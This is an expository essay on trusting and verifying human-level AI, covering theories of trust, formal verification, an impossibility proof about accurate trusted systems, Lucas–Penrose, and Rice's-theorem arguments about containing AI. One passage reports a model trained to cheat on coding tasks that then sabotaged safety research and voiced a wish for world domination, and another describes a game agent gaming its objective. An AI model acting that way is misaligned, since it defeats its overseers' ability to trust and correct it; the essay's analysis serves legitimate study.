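# Trust and verification of human-level AI systems that learn and reason

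## What it means to trust and to verify a system that learns

Human-level AI would match people across most cognitive tasks, though researchers disagree about what counts as a match. People would use such a system to draft contracts, read scans, write software and weigh decisions, and much of the time they would act on its output without redoing the work. They would need good reasons to rely on it and some way to check those reasons. Philosophers developed many of the terms used to discuss trust with other people in mind, and software engineers developed many of the terms used to discuss verification for hand-written programs. These terms need some adjusting before they fit a machine that learns.

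### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

*Trust and Antitrust* (1986), by the philosopher Annette Baier, distinguishes trust from mere reliance. Her example of reliance is Immanuel Kant's neighbours, who used his regular habits as a clock. If he had slept in one morning, they might have felt disappointed, but he would not have betrayed them. To trust someone, on her account, is to depend on that person's good will, which means giving them a chance to do harm and feeling confident that they won't take it. Shoppers who learn that somebody has poisoned food on the shelves may have to keep buying there and count on new security guards to deter the poisoner. They still rely on their fellow customers, but they no longer trust them.

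Baier also asks what a person is trusted with. A trusts B with some valued thing C, and B normally gets some discretion over how to look after it. B can also fail A's trust by exceeding that discretion. A babysitter who paints the nursery purple to improve it has acted in an untrustworthy way, even if he meant it kindly.

Trusting someone involves depending on their good will, and a machine may have none. *Honesty and Its Limits* (Nejati-Mehr, Friedl and Ward, 2026) therefore reserves "trust" for systems that it is appropriate to treat as persons, and uses "reliance" for the rest. It also argues that a business partner who notices an error in his own favour in a draft contract has no duty to point it out, but that a friend would have one. Nobody has settled what role an AI assistant plays, so it is unclear exactly how forthcoming it should be.

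In *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Jacovi, Marasović, Miller and Goldberg (2020) drop good will from the requirements for trust. They observe that people attribute intentions to AI models anyway, so "reliance" is the wrong word for what users do. In their definition, a person trusts a model to keep a "contract" when she perceives it as capable of doing so and accepts vulnerability to its actions. The contract can be any explicitly stated expectation, such as correct answers or equal treatment of applicants of different races. There is no trust if the user runs no risk, so experiments that simply ask volunteers whether they trust a model on a trivial task do not measure trust.

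This comes close to what engineers usually mean by trusting a system: relying on it in the belief that it will do what they expect of it. (A 2025 proof about human-level reasoning uses a strict formal sense, in which trusting a system means assuming that it is accurate and never gives a false answer.)

Stating the contract changes what counts as a reason for trust. Suppose a model that scores loan applicants is right half the time, no better than chance. If an explanation shows that it does well on some kinds of applicant and badly on others, a loan officer can start trusting it on the kinds it handles well. She can do so because she can now anticipate its errors, even though its overall success rate has not changed.

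For Jacovi and Miller, a model is trustworthy if it is capable of fulfilling the contract, whatever anyone believes about it, so people can trust an untrustworthy model and ignore a trustworthy one. Trust is *warranted* only when trustworthiness causes it. Their example is a polished interface. Well-funded teams tend to produce both better models and better-looking interfaces, so a user who judges a model by its interface will often be right. But if the model gets worse and the interface stays the same, her trust won't change, because the model's quality never caused it. A user can therefore have unwarranted trust in a good model, and nothing goes wrong until the model changes. Researchers can test for this by measuring how much users trust a system, degrading or improving the model, and measuring again. The change in trust indicates how much of it was warranted. Jacovi and Miller found few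 studies of this kind, and the results were discouraging. In one experiment, even data scientists were susceptible to unwarranted trust.

Standards bodies use "trustworthiness" more broadly. The technical specification ISO/IEC TS 5723, which *Update Opacity* (2026) discusses, defines it as the ability to meet stakeholders' expectations "in a verifiable way". Its list of properties includes accountability, privacy, controllability and reliability, which is how consistently and predictably a system does its task under the conditions of use. A system that behaves perfectly but that nobody can check is not trustworthy under this definition, whereas under Jacovi and Miller's it is trustworthy and people merely lack the evidence. Their usage is clearer because it separates the property from the evidence for it.

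A patient might believe a doctor because she cites respectable studies, or because she has a long record of correct diagnoses. Jacovi and Miller call trust in a model intrinsic when the user understands the model's actual reasoning and it matches the user's idea of good reasoning, and extrinsic when the trust comes from observed behaviour. Extrinsic trust is trust in the evaluation, and it depends on how well the test cases match the cases the user will meet later.

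### Verification, validation and specification

Verification checks whether a system or an output meets a stated requirement, and validation checks whether that requirement is the one people need met. Carnegie Mellon University's *Verification and Validation in Artificial Intelligence* (2018) phrases these as two questions an engineer might ask, "Did I solve the problem correctly?" and "Did I solve the correct problem?" A specification states what the system must and must not do, precisely enough that the system can be checked against it.

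A system can pass verification but fail validation. The statistician David Hand, in a column on validating AI, recalls a game-playing system whose main objective was to avoid losing. It learned to kill itself at level 1 because this kept it from losing at level 2. That met the specification, which had left out what its writers wanted. Hand compares this to the principal–agent problem in economics, in which someone hires a person whose aims don't quite match their own.

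With Shakeel Khan of the British tax authority, Hand and Khan (2020), in *Validating and Verifying AI Systems*, Hand had set out five questions for anyone who wants to know whether an AI system is doing what they want:

1. Did the developers formulate the objective properly?
2. Is the software free of bugs?
3. Does the system rest on properly representative data?
4. Can it cope with anomalies and glitches in the data?
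5. Is it accurate enough for the task?

Suppose a bank asks these questions about a program that decides on loans. The bank can work on the objective before it looks at any data. It does not want to discriminate, but there are several mutually incompatible definitions of discrimination, so it has to choose one. It can check for bugs with software testing and, occasionally, mathematical proof. Representative data are hard to get, because the bank's records cover people it accepted as customers in the past, and future applicants will differ from them.

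Small anomalies can do disproportionate damage. Hand and Khan cite researchers who changed 2% of the pixels in an image, none of them on the main object, and almost always fooled image-recognition systems. They would like a system to stop when it recognises that an input is too strange, as a robot lawnmower stops at the edge of the lawn. Whether a system is accurate enough depends on the measure. Most assessments use the share of cases the system gets wrong, which treats granting a bad loan and refusing a good one as equally serious.

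The bank can make progress on all five because people can write down the objective once they agree on it, and because the bank eventually learns which borrowers repaid. A model that writes prose is harder to verify, partly because of how it is made.

### How a model gets its behaviour

A large language model, the kind of system behind today's AI assistants, is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. In the first phase of training, called pretraining, the model predicts the next fragment of text in a vast collection of documents. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the parameters to make the correct fragments slightly more probable. In post-training, developers adjust the parameters further to promote knowledgeable and helpful responses and suppress harmful ones. Developers choose the data, the procedure and the kinds of response to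 encourage, but nobody writes line-by-line instructions for how the model should summarise a contract. This is why Anthropic's *The persona selection model* describes AI assistants as "grown".

Such indirect methods can have surprising side effects, of a kind that programmers don't expect when they edit a line of ordinary code. Anthropic trained its model Claude to cheat on coding tasks and found that it also began to sabotage safety research and express a desire for world domination. When the trainers explicitly asked for the cheating, the model no longer expressed that desire. Anthropic's proposed explanation is that the training taught the model something about the character it was playing, and a character who cheats on request need not be malicious.

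### A program that sorts and a model that summarises

Sorting a list of numbers has a requirement that fits in a sentence. Software Foundations' *Insertion Sort*, a textbook chapter on verified programming, counts a function *f* as a correct sorting algorithm if, for every list *L*:

*f*(*L*) is a permutation of *L*, and *f*(*L*) is in ascending order.

Both conditions are necessary. A program that always returned the empty list would satisfy the ordering condition, and one that returned its input unchanged would satisfy the permutation condition. Together they allow exactly one correct output for each list of numbers.

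Beckert, Sanders and colleagues, in *Formally Verifying an Efficient Sorter*, verified a fast sorting program written in some 900 lines of Java. They proved that, for every input up to an enormous maximum length, the program finishes, sorts the input, loses nothing and throws no errors, assuming the machine does not run out of memory. The top-level specification takes 8 lines, but the proof required another 2,500 lines of annotation to guide it, a million steps and about four person-months of work. The work also revealed that the original version would run forever on an array that contained the same single value many times.

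Such errors can go unnoticed through years of ordinary use. TimSort, a sorting algorithm from 2002, became the default in Python, Java and Android, and ran on billions of devices. In 2013 a team that included de Gouw and de Boer, of the Dutch research institute CWI, tried to prove it correct and couldn't, because certain inputs would crash it. The program checked a condition on the last three sorted segments it had found, but it needed to check the last four. The team made that change and proved the new version correct.

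A proof covers only what the specification mentions. Software Foundations proves that insertion sort sorts correctly, but it proves nothing about speed. The running time grows with the square of the list's length, so the proven program would be useless to someone with a hundred million records. More generally, the textbook says that you cannot prove you have the right specification, because the requirement starts out as an informal idea in your mind. You can state the requirement in two different ways and prove the two equivalent, which builds some confidence.

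Suppose a model is asked to summarize a forty-page supply contract in one page for the owner of a small firm. Some requirements are easy to specify. A program can count the words and confirm that every date and sum in the summary also appears in the contract. It is much harder to specify that every statement must follow from the contract, because that requires a formal account of what English sentences mean and what legal clauses imply. The summary must also leave out nothing important, but what is important depends on the reader. A clause that renews the contract automatically unless the buyer gives ninety days' notice may matter a great deal to the owner of a small firm and hardly at all to a company with a legal department.

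A summary made up entirely of true statements can mislead. Nejati-Mehr and colleagues borrow an example in which John asks his new girlfriend, Mary, whether she has seen her ex-boyfriend, Valentino, this week. She answers that Valentino has been sick with mononucleosis for two weeks. This is true, but she also had a date with him the night before. A summary that correctly reports the owner's right to cancel but omits the cancellation fee misleads the owner in the same way.

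A model could perhaps write the specification. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, finds that this makes formal specification easier, because people express safety requirements in ordinary language and formal languages take expertise. It also finds that the translation can differ in meaning from the original, a problem nobody has solved. Someone would still have to validate the result, and the tools for that are weak. *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026) points out that most existing work judges a specification by whether a given program satisfies it, which reveals little about whether it captures what the programmer meant.

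### Four difficulties

The summarising model differs from the sorter in four ways that matter for checking. Nobody can write its full specification, its workings are opaque, it changes as it learns, and its output may be as good as anything the checker could produce.

Opacity is a problem because the proofs about sorters relied on the code. Each line of Java has a defined meaning, so a proving tool can work out step by step what the program will do. A developer can print every parameter of a language model and learn very little from the printout. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* (2025) quotes the Harvard researcher Martin Wattenberg, who compares working on these models to growing tomatoes, since you can water the plant and weed around it with no idea how it works. *Autonomous artificial intelligence, scientific research, and human values* bases trust in an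 AI tool on testing its output and understanding how it works. Without that understanding, trust has to depend almost entirely on the tests. Making the model readable would only partly help. Jacovi and Miller note that even a simple, legible model gives a layman no intrinsic trust if he doesn't know what good reasoning about the task looks like.

A proof about a sorting program holds until someone edits the code, but an AI system that adapts "departs from its initial specs", as Hand puts it. Some systems adapt continuously while in use, whereas language models mostly keep their parameters fixed between releases and change when the developer ships an update. Even when a model stays the same, the conditions it operates in can change. Hand and Khan observe that the average behaviour of traffic shifts as more driverless cars appear. In health care, *When is AI “just another innovation”?* warns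 that a model validated on one dataset may perform differently in another organisation with other patients, workflows and record-keeping habits. *Trustworthy AI Software Engineers* (2026) concludes that nobody can establish trustworthiness once and for all.

Anyone can check that a list is in order by reading down it once, but checking a contract summary properly requires reading the contract, which is the work the owner was trying to avoid. *Artificial intelligence in pathology* makes the same point about diagnostic tools: if verification takes as much effort as working without AI, the tool has only shifted the work from doing the task to checking it. A tool that makes frequent but obvious errors may therefore be more useful than one that makes rarer, subtler ones.

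Effort is the smaller problem, since a firm can always pay for more of it. Testers usually run a system on cases with known answers, which someone has to supply. As long as the system is clearly worse than its examiners, they can attribute most disagreements to its mistakes. Once it is about as good as they are, they can't tell from a disagreement which side is wrong. The lawyer who objects to a line in the summary may have misread the clause herself.

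## A proof that accuracy, trust and human-level reasoning cannot all hold

If people could assume that a system never gives a false answer, they could solve certain problems that the system itself cannot. In *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, Panigrahy and Sharan (2025) proved this for systems that analyse computer programs. They conclude that no system can be accurate, trusted and capable of human-level reasoning all at once, under strict definitions of the three terms. Most of what is debatable is in those definitions. The short proof adapts work that Kurt Gödel and Alan Turing did in the 1930s.

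### The definitions

Panigrahy and Sharan define an AI system as one that takes an instance of a task and either solves it or abstains, for example by outputting "don't know". It doesn't have to prove its answer. It may use randomness, so it can answer an instance on one run and abstain on the next.

A system is *accurate* if, on every instance, it either answers correctly or abstains by outputting "don't know". If the system is randomized, every answer it has any chance of giving must be correct. A system that always abstains is therefore accurate.

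A set of people, *H*, *trusts* a system if everyone in *H* assumes that it is accurate. The assumption may come from a mathematical proof, from tests or from both, and it may be mistaken. This strict definition doesn't require trust to be "warranted", as Jacovi, Marasović, Miller and Goldberg use the word.

A system has *human-level reasoning* if it has a non-zero chance of solving each instance that some human can provably solve. This is much stricter than matching people across most tasks, because a single exception disqualifies the system. A person who abstains whenever she is unsure would fail, since specialists can prove things that she can't. But the definition is also very lax in one respect, because a system that flips a coin over every yes-or-no question has a chance of getting each one right and so counts as human-level on those questions.

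Panigrahy and Sharan defend the definition with an analogy to chess. If a supposedly human-level system struggled with positions that most players could provably solve without much difficulty, it would arguably lack some part of human cognition. They note that many advanced chess engines still misjudge positions that human experts find fairly easy, and they attribute this to the engines' narrow approach.

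The 2025 version called accuracy "safety" and human-level reasoning "artificial general intelligence". The version for the 2026 FORC conference, *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, changed both names and tied trust to a particular set of people rather than to scientific acceptance. The new names are better, since a system that never makes a false claim could still be dangerous in other ways.

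### A program that does the opposite

The halting problem is to decide whether a given program will finish or run forever on a given input. Turing (1937) proved that no algorithm can decide this correctly in every case. Strachey (1965), in *An impossible program*, fitted a version of the proof into a letter to a computing journal. If someone had written a perfect checker, we could write a program that runs the checker on its own code and does the opposite of whatever the checker predicts, so the prediction would be wrong.

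Panigrahy and Sharan apply this trick to a checker that can abstain. Call the AI system *A*. For now, assume that *A* is deterministic, meaning that it always gives the same answer to the same question, and that it always finishes. Its task is to classify programs as "always halts" or "does not always halt", or to output "don't know". The troublesome program, *G*, has two steps:

1. Run *A* on the question of whether *G* always halts.
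2. If the answer is "always halts", loop forever. Otherwise, stop.

*G* can refer to itself without any special machinery. A programmer can write a program that takes the text of any program and poses the question of how that program would behave if given its own text. She then gives her program its own text as input.

*A* has three possible outputs:

| *A*'s output about *G* | What *G* then does | Is *A*'s claim true? |
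|---|---|---|
| "always halts" | loops forever | no |
| "does not always halt" | stops | no |
| "don't know" | stops | *A* made no claim |

An accurate system can't give either of the first two outputs, so it must output "don't know", and *G* halts. The people in *H*, who assume that *A* is accurate, can go through the same three rows and conclude that *G* always halts. They have solved an instance that *A* has no chance of solving, so *A* lacks human-level reasoning.

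Turing's theorem implies that every checker fails on some program, but people might fail on the same program, so the theorem alone doesn't prove that accuracy, trust and human-level reasoning cannot all hold. Panigrahy and Sharan add that people who assume the checker is accurate can settle the case on which it has to abstain.

*A* can also work through most of the reasoning in the three rows. In *A Mechanical Proof of the Unsolvability of the Halting Problem*, Boyer and Moore (1982) supplied the definitions and intermediate steps of such a proof, and their program checked them, so machines can handle this kind of reasoning. *A* could derive the statement "if *A* is accurate, then *G* always halts". But if it then assumed its own accuracy and output "always halts", *G* would loop and *A* would not be accurate. The people in *H* can safely draw the conclusion because *G*'s behaviour depends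 on *A*'s output, not theirs.

In this simple version, people don't need to trust *A*, because they can run *G* and watch it stop. Trusting *A* only saves them the time it takes to run *G*. So an accurate, deterministic system that always finishes doesn't meet the definition of human-level reasoning, whether or not anyone trusts it. Trust matters more in the general proof, where running the program can't settle the question.

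### Randomized systems

A real system might answer differently from one run to the next, or never finish at all. *G* would then be unpredictable too, or would hang while it waited for *A*. Panigrahy and Sharan get around this with execution traces. A trace is a complete record of the steps that a system took on one run, so for a randomized system it includes how the random choices came out. Their general program takes two inputs, a program *P* and a purported trace *T*, and works as follows:

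1. If *T* is not a valid record of *A* running on *P*, stop.
2. If *T* is valid and ends in the verdict that *P* always halts, run *P* on the pair (*P*, *T*) and output the result with "Not" in front of it.
3. Otherwise, stop.

Suppose that *A* is accurate. Checking a finished record takes finite time, so the program halts unless it reaches the second step. It reaches that step only when *A* has declared that *P* always halts. Because *A* is accurate, *P* does always halt, so running it also finishes. The program therefore halts on every input, and anyone who assumes that *A* is accurate can prove this.

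Now suppose that on some run *A* output "always halts" about this program. If the program is given its own text and the trace of that run, it reaches the second step, where it has to output "Not" followed by its own output on the same input. No output can satisfy that, and the program would call itself forever. *A*'s verdict would therefore be false, so an accurate system can never give it.

A single trace with the wrong answer is enough for the proof. If *A* had a one-in-a-billion chance of answering "always halts", a trace with that answer would exist, and somebody could feed it to the program. The proof also holds if *A* sometimes runs forever, because the program reads only finished traces and never waits for *A*. It holds regardless of how *A* works inside, as long as *A* is a program, which a large language model is.

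The proof depends on the assumption of accuracy here, because the program has infinitely many possible inputs and nobody can establish that it always halts by trying them all.

### A version with a time limit

Panigrahy and Sharan also prove a finite version, since every real computation has a deadline and results about programs that run forever can seem remote from practice. Here *T* is a limit on the number of steps, no longer a trace. The new program queries *A* about whether the program itself will halt within *T* steps. If *A* outputs "does not halt in given time limit", the program stops at once. Otherwise it loops forever.

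People who trust *A* can reason that the program stops only if *A* has output that it won't stop within *T* steps. Since *A* is accurate, that output would be true, so the program does not stop within *T* steps. The proof is equally short whether *T* is a thousand or a trillion.

*A* can't give the same answer quickly. If it answered after *T*′ steps, the program would stop at step *T*′ + *c*, where *c* is a small fixed number. If *T*′ were less than *T* − *c*, the program would stop before the deadline and make *A*'s answer false. An accurate system that runs for at most about *T* − *c* steps must therefore output "don't know". If *T* is a trillion and *c* is a hundred, *A* needs almost a trillion steps to give an answer that people can prove in a paragraph. After that it can answer truthfully, because the program will stop only after the deadline.

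*A* could always get the answer by simulating the program for *T* steps. The theorem shows that *A* has no faster way to get it, although people who trust *A* do.

The same reasoning applies to problems that look different, such as graph reachability, where the task is to decide whether a route leads from one point of a network to another. If each state of the program is a point and each step is a link, the task is to decide whether the program can reach a state in which it has stopped. On a suitable network of size *T*, an accurate system again needs nearly *T* steps to answer "not reachable", while the human proof stays the same length.

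The same argument applies to planning, without the deadline. The states are the program's configurations, the moves are its steps, and the goal is a halted configuration. An accurate planner must abstain on some problem that has no solution, although people who trust the planner can prove that it has none. If the planner also always finishes, a similar construction gives a problem that does have a solution, and people can prove that the solution exists but the planner cannot.

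### Harmful programs

People who check software usually care more about whether it does damage than whether it halts. Panigrahy and Sharan define a program as harmless if it never enters any state listed in advance as harmful. Suppose the list includes deleting a customer's files. A programmer writes a program that runs *A* to check whether the program itself is harmless. If *A* outputs "harmless", the program deletes the files; otherwise, it does nothing.

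An accurate system can't declare this program harmless, so the program never deletes anything and is therefore harmless. People who trust *A* can prove this, but *A* can't output it. The construction also requires that *A* always finishes and never enters a harmful state while it runs. If *A* did enter a harmful state, any program that called it would automatically be harmful.

The proof applies to any property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others don't, not just to deleting files. It needs one program that has the property and another that lacks it, and it makes the troublesome program imitate whichever one contradicts *A*. Rice's theorem of 1953 covers the same class of properties, which includes whether a program meant to recognise prime numbers always gives the right result.

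When an accurate checker tests programs for harm, it withholds approval from at least one harmless program but never approves a harmful one. For someone deciding what software to install, that failure is better than approving a harmful program.

### Replacing accuracy with calibration

Panigrahy and Sharan also consider calibration, a weaker requirement than never being wrong. Calibration usually means that a system's stated confidence matches how often it is right. Here, confidence is the probability *p* that a randomized system outputs "halts" when asked about a given program. If *p* is above zero, the program's actual probability of halting must be within 0.25 of *p*. A matching rule applies to "does not halt". A system that always abstains on a program satisfies both rules for that program.

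The tolerance of 0.25 is generous, but the rules apply to every program separately. Calibration is usually averaged over many cases, so a system could be well calibrated by that measure and still break these rules on particular programs.

The troublesome program now queries *A* about itself repeatedly to estimate whether *p*, the probability that *A* answers "halts", is above or below one half. It uses a procedure from the study of multi-armed bandit problems that compares two uncertain options and picks the better one with at most a 1% chance of error. Here the procedure compares *p* with the probability that a fair coin lands heads. If it picks *p* as higher, the program loops forever. If it picks the coin, the program stops.

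| *p*, how often *A* outputs "halts" | How often the program halts | What calibration requires |
|---|---|---|
| above 0.5 | at most 0.01 | more than 0.25 |
| exactly 0.5 | at most 0.1 | between 0.25 and 0.75 |
| above 0 but below 0.5 | at least 0.99 | less than 0.75 |
| 0 | at least 0.99 | nothing |

When *p* is exactly one half, there is no better option, and the comparison usually doesn't end. *A* breaks the rule in each of the first three rows, so a calibrated system must have *p* = 0. The program then halts with probability at least 0.99, and people who assume that *A* is calibrated can prove this, but *A* never outputs "halts".

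Panigrahy and Sharan conclude that *A* abstains every time, which is slightly stronger than their proof establishes. The true probability of not halting is close to zero, so *A* could output "does not halt" up to a quarter of the time and stay within the tolerance. The main point still holds, because *A* never gives the correct answer.

### What people prove when they trust the system

Without any assumption about *A*, the people in *H* can prove only that if *A* is accurate, the general program always halts. *A* could prove that too. The people in *H* then use their belief that *A* is accurate to conclude that the program always halts. The argument depends mainly on whether this counts as a provably correct solution. Panigrahy and Sharan say it does because, for the people who trust *A*, the condition holds.

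If *A* has an undiscovered fault, the proof can lead people to a false conclusion. Suppose that *A* wrongly outputs "always halts" about *G*. The people in *H* would still argue that *G* stops, even though it loops forever, because their argument is only as sound as their grounds for trusting *A*.

The theorem's strict definition of accuracy limits what it implies about the AI systems people use today. Language models sometimes give false answers, so they are not accurate in this sense, and the theorem places no limit on how well an inaccurate system can reason. A system that is right 99.9% of the time could still match people on every problem they can solve. The theorem also allows users to rely on such a system, knowing that it will occasionally be wrong. Panigrahy and Sharan say that looser definitions could allow all three goals together and still be useful in practice. The theorem applies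 most directly to systems that answer only when they have a machine-checked proof, since people might reasonably assume that such a system never makes a false claim.

Panigrahy and Sharan argue that teaching *A* the answer it lacks would leave its successor with the same problem. Developers could train that successor, *A*′, to output "always halts" when someone asks about the program for *A*, but somebody could then write a new program that refers to *A*′.

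A second AI system, *B*, that assumes *A* is accurate can follow the same steps as the people and correctly output that *A*'s troublesome program always halts. *B* has a troublesome program of its own, which *A* might solve in turn. So the proof shows a difference between a system and any outsider that trusts it, whether the outsider is a person or another AI system.

The same trick works on people. A program could show Alice, a careful programmer, its own code and ask her whether it always halts. If she presses "yes" within an hour, the program loops forever; otherwise it stops. If Alice never makes a false claim, she can't press "yes", although her colleague Bob, who trusts her, can prove that the program halts. Alice can work this out too and tell Bob, but she can't give the program that answer. By the standard that Panigrahy and Sharan set for AI systems, Alice would lack human-level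 reasoning.

They reply to such worries that they don't claim people are strictly better reasoners. They accept that human reasoning is limited and prone to error, and claim only that the people who trust an accurate system can solve some instances that it can't. That is a fair account of what they proved. But if an honest and careful person can fail the same test, failing it is weak evidence that a system reasons less well than a person.

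### Lucas and Penrose

Philosophers have argued for decades over a more ambitious claim, that Gödel's work shows the human mind is not a machine. *Minds, Machines and Goedel* (Lucas, 1961) is the best-known early statement of this claim. Its argument begins with a formal system, which is a fixed set of axioms and rules for deriving statements from them. Gödel showed how to construct, in any such system that can handle simple arithmetic, a formula that amounts to "This formula is unprovable in the system". If the system proved the formula, the formula would be false. A consistent system therefore can't prove it, so the formula is true.

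Lucas then argues that a machine has only a definite number of kinds of operation and starting assumptions, so somebody with enough time and paper could write its workings down as a formal system. That system has a Gödel formula, which the machine can't produce as true but a person can see is true by following Gödel's reasoning. Lucas concludes that for any machine there is something a mind can do that the machine can't, so no machine is a complete model of the mind.

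Some of the objections and replies are nearly the same as in the debate over *A*. If someone adds the missing formula to the machine, or builds in a procedure for adding such formulas endlessly, Lucas replies that the result is a different machine with a different Gödel formula. Turing had already objected that a person who beats one machine in this way has won only a "petty triumph", since nobody can triumph over all machines at once. Lucas answers that he needs to beat only one machine at a time, the one his opponent proposes as a model of the mind.

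The most serious objection concerns consistency. Lucas grants that to call the Gödel formula true, a person must be able to say the machine is consistent. Gödel's second theorem shows that a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency. If people are machines, they may be unable to establish their own consistency, in which case they can't be sure their own Gödel formula is true.

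The philosopher Hilary Putnam suggested to Lucas that people might be inconsistent machines. In ordinary logic, everything follows from a contradiction, so an inconsistent machine can prove its Gödel formula, and Lucas's argument doesn't apply to it. Lucas replied that human inconsistencies are mistakes, which people give up when they notice them, whereas an inconsistent machine would assert anything. He added that people have to assume their own consistency in order to think at all. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel’s Theorem* points out that people might have to assume this and still be inconsistent.

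Paul Benacerraf objected in 1967 that a formal system matching a human mind might be too complicated for anyone to construct its Gödel formula. People could then be machines without ever being able to find their own Gödel formula. Lucas thought that other mathematicians, and computers, could help. Whiteley, in *Minds, Machines and Godel* (1962), called Lucas's argument something like a "logical conjuring-trick" and applied it to Lucas himself with the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula". Lucas would be inconsistent if he asserted it, but if he can't consistently assert it, then it is true. He is then in much the same position as Alice, with a truth he is unable to assert consistently.

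The physicist Roger Penrose revived the argument in two books, and gave it a new form in the second, published in 1994. Suppose that a formal system *F* captures all of my reasoning. I know that my reasoning is sound, so *F* is sound, and so is *F*′, which is *F* plus the assumption that I am *F*. I therefore know that the Gödel sentence of *F*′ is true. But *F*′ can't prove that sentence, although by the original supposition it captures all of my reasoning. This is a contradiction, so no formal system captures my reasoning.

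David Chalmers identified "I know that my reasoning is sound" as the weakest step, and argued that this claim leads to a contradiction by itself. Drew McDermott pointed to the history of mathematics. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough for any map, and nobody exposed the error in it until 1890. Penrose replied that such mistakes are correctable, and that only what mathematicians hold to be "unassailably" true has to be sound. McDermott found that notion too vague. Gödel concluded more cautiously in a 1951 lecture that either the human mind surpasses every finite machine or some mathematical problems are absolutely unsolvable.

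Panigrahy and Sharan claim much less than Lucas or Penrose, which makes their argument stronger. Their proof requires people to assume that *A* is accurate, which is how the theorem explicitly defines trust, but it doesn't require anyone to know that human reasoning is consistent. They also don't claim that every machine falls short of the human mind, since the theorem doesn't cover machines that sometimes make false claims.

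In *Minds, Machines and Gödel*, a retrospect on the debate, Lucas (2003) explains that he used Gödel's theorem rather than Turing's because Gödel's raises questions of truth, even though Turing's is easier to prove and applies directly to machines. Panigrahy and Sharan use a construction much like Turing's, but they also get a truth that outsiders can recognise, because they add the trust assumption that the checker is accurate.

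*Provability of Consistency* (2026) challenges Lucas and Penrose on different grounds. It argues that Gödel's formula for consistency demands more than consistency requires. In another sense, it argues, the standard axioms for whole-number arithmetic can verify their own consistency, so a machine need not have the blind spot that Lucas described. However much *A* can prove about its own consistency, though, its troublesome program will still contradict it if *A* outputs "always halts".

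### How often the hard cases would arise

These results all concern the worst case. Panigrahy and Sharan accept that an accurate, trusted system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems. They compare their theorem to Gödel's and Turing's, which also rest on specially constructed cases but still establish real limits. They also speculate that once AI systems have general abilities, programs that call the system checking them may not be far-fetched.

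As of December 2026, the theorem seemed to have no published reply, but an earlier argument from computability did. In 2021 Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues argued that nobody can guarantee that a sufficiently complex AI will never take an unsafe action. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from CSER, a Cambridge research centre on existential risk, answered that their argument does not rule out practical work on making future systems safe. The same seems true of the theorem, because a proof that some program defeats every accurate checker does not show how many useful programs do.

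Panigrahy and Sharan are right that self-reference is plausible, because plenty of software already calls language models and developers ask the same models to review it. But calling a model to summarise an email doesn't make a program impossible to check. The troublesome programs are hard to check because they do the opposite of the verdict on themselves, and someone would have to write them that way on purpose. A malware author might write one, such as the file-deleting program. If the company's scanner is accurate, it will never approve that program, so the program will never delete anything. Going without the program won't harm the company, because nobody needed it.

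## Limits on checking a program's behaviour in general

The programs that defeat the checker in Panigrahy and Sharan's proof all call that checker, but many programs that don't call it are also hard to check. In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice proved that, for almost any yes-or-no question about what programs compute, no algorithm can answer it correctly for every program. Several researchers have since used his theorem to argue that nobody can verify the safety of advanced AI.

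### Rice's theorem

Rice's theorem concerns what a program computes, meaning the output, if any, that it gives for each input. A property of what a program computes is non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't. For any such property, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether the program has it. The theorem doesn't cover properties of the code itself. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, gives the example of whether a machine's description has at most 100 states, which can be checked by counting them.

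The proof is a reduction: it shows that a perfect checker would also solve the halting problem, which Turing had proved unsolvable. Suppose a programmer had a checker that could always tell whether a program doubles every number that a user enters. To find out whether some program *X* halts on an input *w*, she could write a wrapper that does the following with any number *y*:

1. Run *X* on *w* and ignore the result.
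2. Output 2*y*.

The wrapper doubles every number if *X* halts on *w*. Otherwise it never reaches step 2, so it outputs nothing. We could therefore use the checker's verdict on the wrapper to decide whether *X* halts on *w*, which no algorithm can do for every *X* and *w*. The same argument works for any other property that a program with no output lacks, because step 2 can run any program that has the property. If a program with no output has the property, step 2 runs a program that lacks it.

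Harmlessness is a property of the latter sort, since a program that never does anything does no harm. In *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016) make step 2 an explicit instruction to harm people. The wrapper then harms people exactly when *X* halts, so no algorithm can decide, for every program and input, whether running the program will hurt anyone. They conclude that nobody can reliably contain a superintelligence, an AI far smarter than the best human minds. Their argument, published in a journal in 2021, is the one CSER answered.

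The proof uses a strict definition of containment, under which a control procedure must stop the machine whenever it would do harm and let it run whenever it wouldn't. The proof therefore doesn't rule out a procedure that stops all harmful actions but also some harmless ones, and such a procedure might protect people perfectly well.

Alfonseca and colleagues add that, by Rice's theorem, no algorithm can decide in general whether a program is superintelligent, so people might not know when such a machine had arrived. But people discovered that computers had overtaken them at chess by playing matches against them, without an algorithm of that kind.

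### Fixed systems and changing ones

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, apply Rice's theorem to alignment. They call a model aligned if a "judge" program would approve its output for every possible input. Even if somebody has already written the judge, no algorithm can decide, for every model, whether the judge would always approve. They stress that this limit applies to checking arbitrary models, and they suggest designing models that people can check.

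Gumbau Mezquita reaches a much more pessimistic conclusion and extends the argument to systems that rewrite themselves. Rice's theorem applies directly to a fixed system. A changing system also has an update rule, which takes the current program and produces its successor. If the rule treats programs alike when they compute the same thing, then whether an update preserves a program's status as safe or unsafe depends only on what the current program computes. Rice's theorem therefore covers this property too, and no algorithm can decide it for every program as long as some programs keep their status and others don't.

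Gumbau Mezquita then claims that no algorithm can decide whether a program known to be safe now will stay safe, and that only a system that has stopped changing could have a lasting certificate. This doesn't follow, as the paper's own example shows. In the example, a program must give an output for every input to have the required property, and the update makes it give no output for any input except 0. No program has the property after the update, so a checker can always correctly predict that a program with the property will lose it. However, no algorithm can decide whether a program had the property before the update.

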